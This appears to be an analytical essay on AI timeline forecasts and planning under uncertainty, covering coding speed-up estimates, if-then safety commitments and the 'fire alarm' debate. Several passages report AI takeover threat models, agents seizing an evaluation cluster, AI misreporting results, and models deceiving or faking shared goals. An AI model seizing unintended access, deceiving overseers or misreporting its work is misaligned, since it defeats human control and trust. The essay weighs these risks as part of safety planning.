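Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over their normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. But a METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, a current speed-up of 1.04 times puts the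 automated coder in spring 2030, and a fourfold speed-up puts it in September 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI already speeds up programmers therefore shifts the date by two and a half years.

In August, Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave him similar dates, but their agreement was a poor reason for extra confidence. Less than three months later, the group inferred from METR's assessment that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

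They then made new forecasts using several methods. Extrapolating from employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, while most of the other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027. Rerunning their existing model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration gave February 2027. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

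### Was the change of mind too large?

An event with a modeled probability of 4% should happen about one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't prove that the model was bad. The event also may not have happened. The 1.7 comes from METR's central estimate and roughly matches a doubled pace with AI causing 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.23, which would not have surprised many people. A forecaster who fully accepts the 1.7 is therefore more certain than METR was.

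Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If there is no deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

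People seem to have discounted AI companies' claims too heavily, though some discount was reasonable because companies have an interest in making their products sound important. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but it would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. However, 18 months is a short test, and progress happened to speed up during that period.

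The swings are a problem for anyone who forecasts from current capability, because outsiders often don't know how capable the best systems are. Those systems may be running only inside the companies that built them, with the public learning about them months later, if at all. An error about current capability also grows when the trend is exponential, as the programmers' example shows. Still, all the medians in the table above fall between 2027 and 2032. That range is wide for a company planning its next product, but narrow compared with the decades between answers in surveys of AI researchers.

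### What the researchers still do

In October 2026, people still ran the research at Anthropic. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant, which limits how large the speed-up can be. As with software releases, faster coding helps only so much if the rest of the work takes as long as before. Kwa, who works at METR but was speaking for himself, has argued similarly that a large increase in code may bring a much smaller increase in research progress.

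The rest of the job depends partly on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. A company with limited chips can't make up for poor taste by trying everything. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at this in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, but only on tasks where the best choice can be verified, which are the tasks on which AI usually looks best. Naam found that in OpenAI's real work, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

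Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, suspects that a shortage of good training data could delay an automated coder somewhat. Brendan Halstead, another member, worries about steps that must happen one after another, and about AI that is capable but can't be trusted to report its results honestly. A company using such AI would need people to check its work, so better technical skills alone wouldn't remove the delay.

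None of these obstacles has an obvious date when it will start or stop mattering, so it is hard to decide how much later they should make a forecast. They are better reasons to widen the forecast's range. Lifland and colleagues reported that his 80% interval for the automated coder in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he already took seriously the possibility that something would delay it for decades.

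### From a data centre to the world

Even if the obstacles turn out to be minor and a company builds a superhuman AI researcher, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the world need not change much as a result. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to make things happen. *Lab vs. Life* explains their comparison with our distant ancestors, who were genetically almost identical to us but had far less control over their surroundings. We gained that control mostly through tools, knowledge and institutions, not changes in our brains. By the same reasoning, an extremely capable AI with no access to bank accounts, laboratories or factories would have little effect, and companies can restrict its access, monitor it and switch it off.

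They also doubt that a system could learn everything it needs in a laboratory. Much of what makes an organisation work is never written down, and some knowledge requires experiments on people. Epic, the American health-records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. A superhuman researcher might design a better tool in an afternoon, but would still have to test it on patients.

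This argument is strong for the ordinary economy, where AI gets power only when people decide to give it some, but weaker if AI can take power without permission. Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects automated research to bring much faster progress within a year or two. He thinks a swarm of AI systems could then try to overthrow a government, and might succeed as early as 2027. The advantages he lists include hacking, persuasion and control of drones, none of which would require most businesses to have adopted AI.

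His closest precedent is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow much the same course. But he also says the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take control of everything, and those are large differences. The incident is good evidence that AI can gain access nobody meant to give it, but much weaker evidence that it could keep power when people were trying to stop it.

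Davidson had drawn a similar distinction in 2023. If AI did what people wanted, he expected its effects to lag behind its abilities. AI might take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do them all, but employers might take around ten years to use it for nearly everything. If AI didn't do what people wanted, its effects could arrive suddenly, when systems that had been held back by human decisions found they could ignore those decisions. He gave about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which he equated with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

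Whether AI can transform the world before it is widely used depends on which of Ord's examples a forecaster means. A takeover might not require wide use, but mass unemployment would. Doubling the global rate of technological progress falls in between. AI could do much of the design work inside one company, but people would still have to build the prototypes and wait for clinical trial results.

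## How can people plan when they cannot date maturity?

A team deciding whether to begin a four-year safety project has to choose now, although forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will come. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues for "broad timelines", which means spreading probability over a wide range of dates and planning for the whole range rather than relying on one forecast.

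One of Ord's reasons is that well-informed people from several fields disagree. Anyone who is confident of a narrow range has to assume they see the question more clearly than nearly everyone else. Individual experts' forecasts are also wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave it a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years.

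Disagreement alone is a fairly weak reason for a wide range, because some of those who disagree may be relying on old evidence. Ord was also writing before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to expect AI sooner. A planner could reasonably move the whole range earlier, but shrinking it to a year or two would be harder to justify, because the same forecasters have repeatedly changed their dates by a year or more.

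Planning for a single date also discards information. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would reach his threshold during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord worries that officials will hear "nobody knows" and choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and does nothing, because the experts also think it could credibly not erupt.

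### Work that pays off early or late

Ord thinks people should put somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. Work on AI safety and governance is also more neglected now than it will be later, so an extra person can probably do more good today. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to hedge against an early date. But the specialists already working on AI risk may have gone too far, betting on an early date rather than hedging against one.

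Some of the most valuable work, such as founding a research field or training students, takes years to produce results. Ord once thought it was too late for him to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. He now gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

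The 80% figure depends heavily on his own forecast. Someone who accepted Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and thought a book would be useless after that threshold would expect the same project to keep less than half its value.

A late date would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more president, different companies may lead AI, and China may make much better chips. Ord therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of today's politics and to stay open to ideas that wouldn't work yet. He also advises them not to say things that would discredit them if AI takes longer than they expected.

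### Knowing what will come but not when

Gwern is more pessimistic about what one person can do with a forecast. In *Timing Technology* he imagines somebody who knew in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion in 2010. It is hard to see what they could have bought, because Facebook didn't exist until 2004 and the public couldn't buy its shares until 2012. An investor who foresaw the success of the car in 1909 had 272 car companies to choose from. Three became the leading companies, and two of those later went bankrupt.

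A society has an easier task because it can back many attempts and needs only one to succeed. It can also return to a failed idea once the missing parts exist. Gwern thinks Charles Babbage, who tried to build a mechanical computer in the 19th century, should have aimed for a small working model instead of a machine that could pay for itself. The model would have shown that programmable computers were possible but limited by slow, bulky mechanical parts, so others could have looked for faster parts.

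Gwern uses a rule called Thompson sampling to describe how a society should spread its bets. Under this rule, the probability of choosing each option equals the current chance that it is the best one. Suppose there are three ways to stop people from stealing AI models, and only one can work. Based on the evidence, A has a 60% chance of being that one, B 30% and C 10%. A funder following the rule draws a random number from 1 to 100 and backs A if it is 60 or lower, B if it is between 61 and 90, and C otherwise.

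Suppose a year's work on the right approach succeeds half the time. If the funder backs A and it fails, the weight on A halves from 60 to 30, while B stays at 30 and C at 10. Dividing by the new total of 70 gives A and B 43% each and C 14%. The funder draws again with these odds, so A is less likely to get money than before but still might. Gwern adds that the best option can change over time, as when batteries get cheaper, so it makes sense to recheck old failures occasionally.

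The example also shows why people may not want to follow the rule. A single funder who always starts with A has a 60% chance of choosing the right approach, compared with 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) for one who draws. But if a hundred funders all start with A, there is a 40% chance that nobody is working on the right approach. If they all draw, about ten will work on C, the least likely approach. Gwern thinks society often depends on overconfident founders to bet on unlikely approaches, and that these founders lose a lot by doing so.

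This is good advice about which safeguards to develop, but it is less helpful for deciding when to start. Sampling works because people can learn from failures and try again, which may not be possible if a safeguard arrives after transformative AI.

### A safeguard that takes four years

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build and costs $200 million. It prevents $1 billion of harm if it is ready before transformative AI arrives, and is useless otherwise. Suppose the chance of transformative AI is 10% within 3 years, 45% within 10 and 70% within 30, with the probability spread evenly inside each period. These chances are illustrative, but not far from Ord's. The median date is then 14 years away.

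A planner who treated the median as a deadline would start in ten years.

| Start | Chance of being ready in time | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 85% | $850 million |
| In 1 year | 80% | $800 million |
| In 3 years | 70% | $700 million |
| In 6 years | 55% | $550 million |
| In 10 years | 50% | $500 million |

Waiting ten years lowers the expected cost from $200 million to $110 million, because there is a 45% chance that AI arrives first and the planner never pays for the safeguard. But waiting leaves a net benefit of $390 million, compared with $650 million for starting now.

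The planner can't decide when to start from the median alone. If transformative AI were certain to arrive between 12 and 16 years from now, the median could still be 14 years, but the planner could wait eight years without any risk of being late. Starting now is valuable because transformative AI might arrive well before the median.

A one-year delay can still make sense if it saves more than the $50 million in expected benefit it gives up. AI coding tools are improving quickly, so a safeguard that is mostly software could well be a quarter cheaper to build in a year. Such a saving is much less likely for a safeguard that needs a new building or an act of Congress.

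Even if work starts now, there is a 15% chance that the safeguard will be too late. A cruder version might take one year and prevent 40% as much harm. Building it as well would cover the period from one to four years from now, when AI has about a 12% chance of arriving. That adds about $47 million of expected benefit, so the cruder version is worth building only if it costs less than that.

### Acting on a trigger

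People can also plan without a date by agreeing to act when AI reaches some measured capability. Karnofsky argues for this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has a certain capability, it will put certain protections in place or delay the model until it has them. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't get such help and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model.

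People who disagree about dates can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect the capability soon will expect to need protections soon, while those who think it is far off will expect to need little more than testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones.

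The main weakness is that the trigger may leave too little time to respond. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is near, but the buffer may have to be very large. The time horizons that METR measures double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly 10,000-fold in the four years it takes to build the safeguard. If the danger began at a horizon of one working month, the trigger would have to be a horizon of about one minute, and hardly anyone would accept a one-minute horizon as a reason to spend $200 million.

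Anthropic's experience suggests this is a practical problem. In May 2025 it turned on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little risk from biological weapons, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, partly because laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly didn't happen.

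Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Such a line would have to come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade others. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without pausing development or doing something close to it.

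In February 2026 Anthropic replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals and regular risk reports. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky believes the old policy did make Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons.

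People can also stop taking a trigger seriously once AI reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if models began to deceive people or pretend to share their developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Nobody made that promise, and some signs turn out to be less alarming than they looked in advance. But it is easy to decide that a sign is less alarming after it has appeared, when stopping has become harder.

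One compromise is to do the slow work before the trigger. Suppose the safeguard takes three years to design, at a cost of $80 million, and a final year to build, at a cost of $120 million. The planner could finish the design now and begin construction only when a trigger gives a year's warning. This saves at most $120 million. If the trigger failed one time in seven, the expected loss would be about $121 million, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the trigger failed less often than that. Anthropic's experience gives little reason to expect such reliability.

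### Will there be a fire alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no warning will ever bring general agreement that it is time to act. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group stay put because they don't want to look frightened, and that a fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave.

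Yudkowsky expects many signs of progress in AI, but no clear warning that the goal is near. Each advance can mean either that AI is getting close or that the task was easier than people had thought, as many concluded after a computer won at chess. He also expects most experts to feel that the goal is far away until somebody reaches it, because they judge by what they themselves know how to build. He once asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Models passed 90% in 2019, soon after the two years ran out.

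A reader's comment on the essay explains how an event can be close without seeming any closer. If somebody rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. AI forecasts haven't followed quite this pattern, because the expected wait has shortened. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, forecasts on Metaculus put the first "truly general AI" in 2049 as of 2021, in 2037 as of 2022 and in 2033 as of 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to ten in two years. Forecasters did get some warning, but anyone who had planned around 2049 would have needed a new plan.

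Grace (2021), the researcher behind the AI Impacts surveys, replies that people rarely escape danger in the way Yudkowsky describes, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even when a fire alarm rang. She thinks concern normally builds gradually. A few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, others look for more evidence, and it becomes easier to worry in public. Scientists became concerned about genetic engineering and damage to the ozone layer in roughly this way. She admits it isn't obvious that this process is good enough for AI.

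Grace also points out that fire alarms work partly because somebody decided in advance what everyone should do when one sounds. A person who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and the people who follow it later can say they are only obeying it. This is a good argument for agreeing on triggers early, even imperfect ones. Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay adds that schools drill children to leave when the alarm sounds, so institutions may need to practise their response to an AI trigger as well as write it down.

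Her examples suggest that people can act without an alarm, though not necessarily quickly. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, and governments agreed in 1987, 13 years later, to limit them worldwide. Under the chances assumed for the four-year safeguard, transformative AI has a 49% chance of arriving in less than 13 years.
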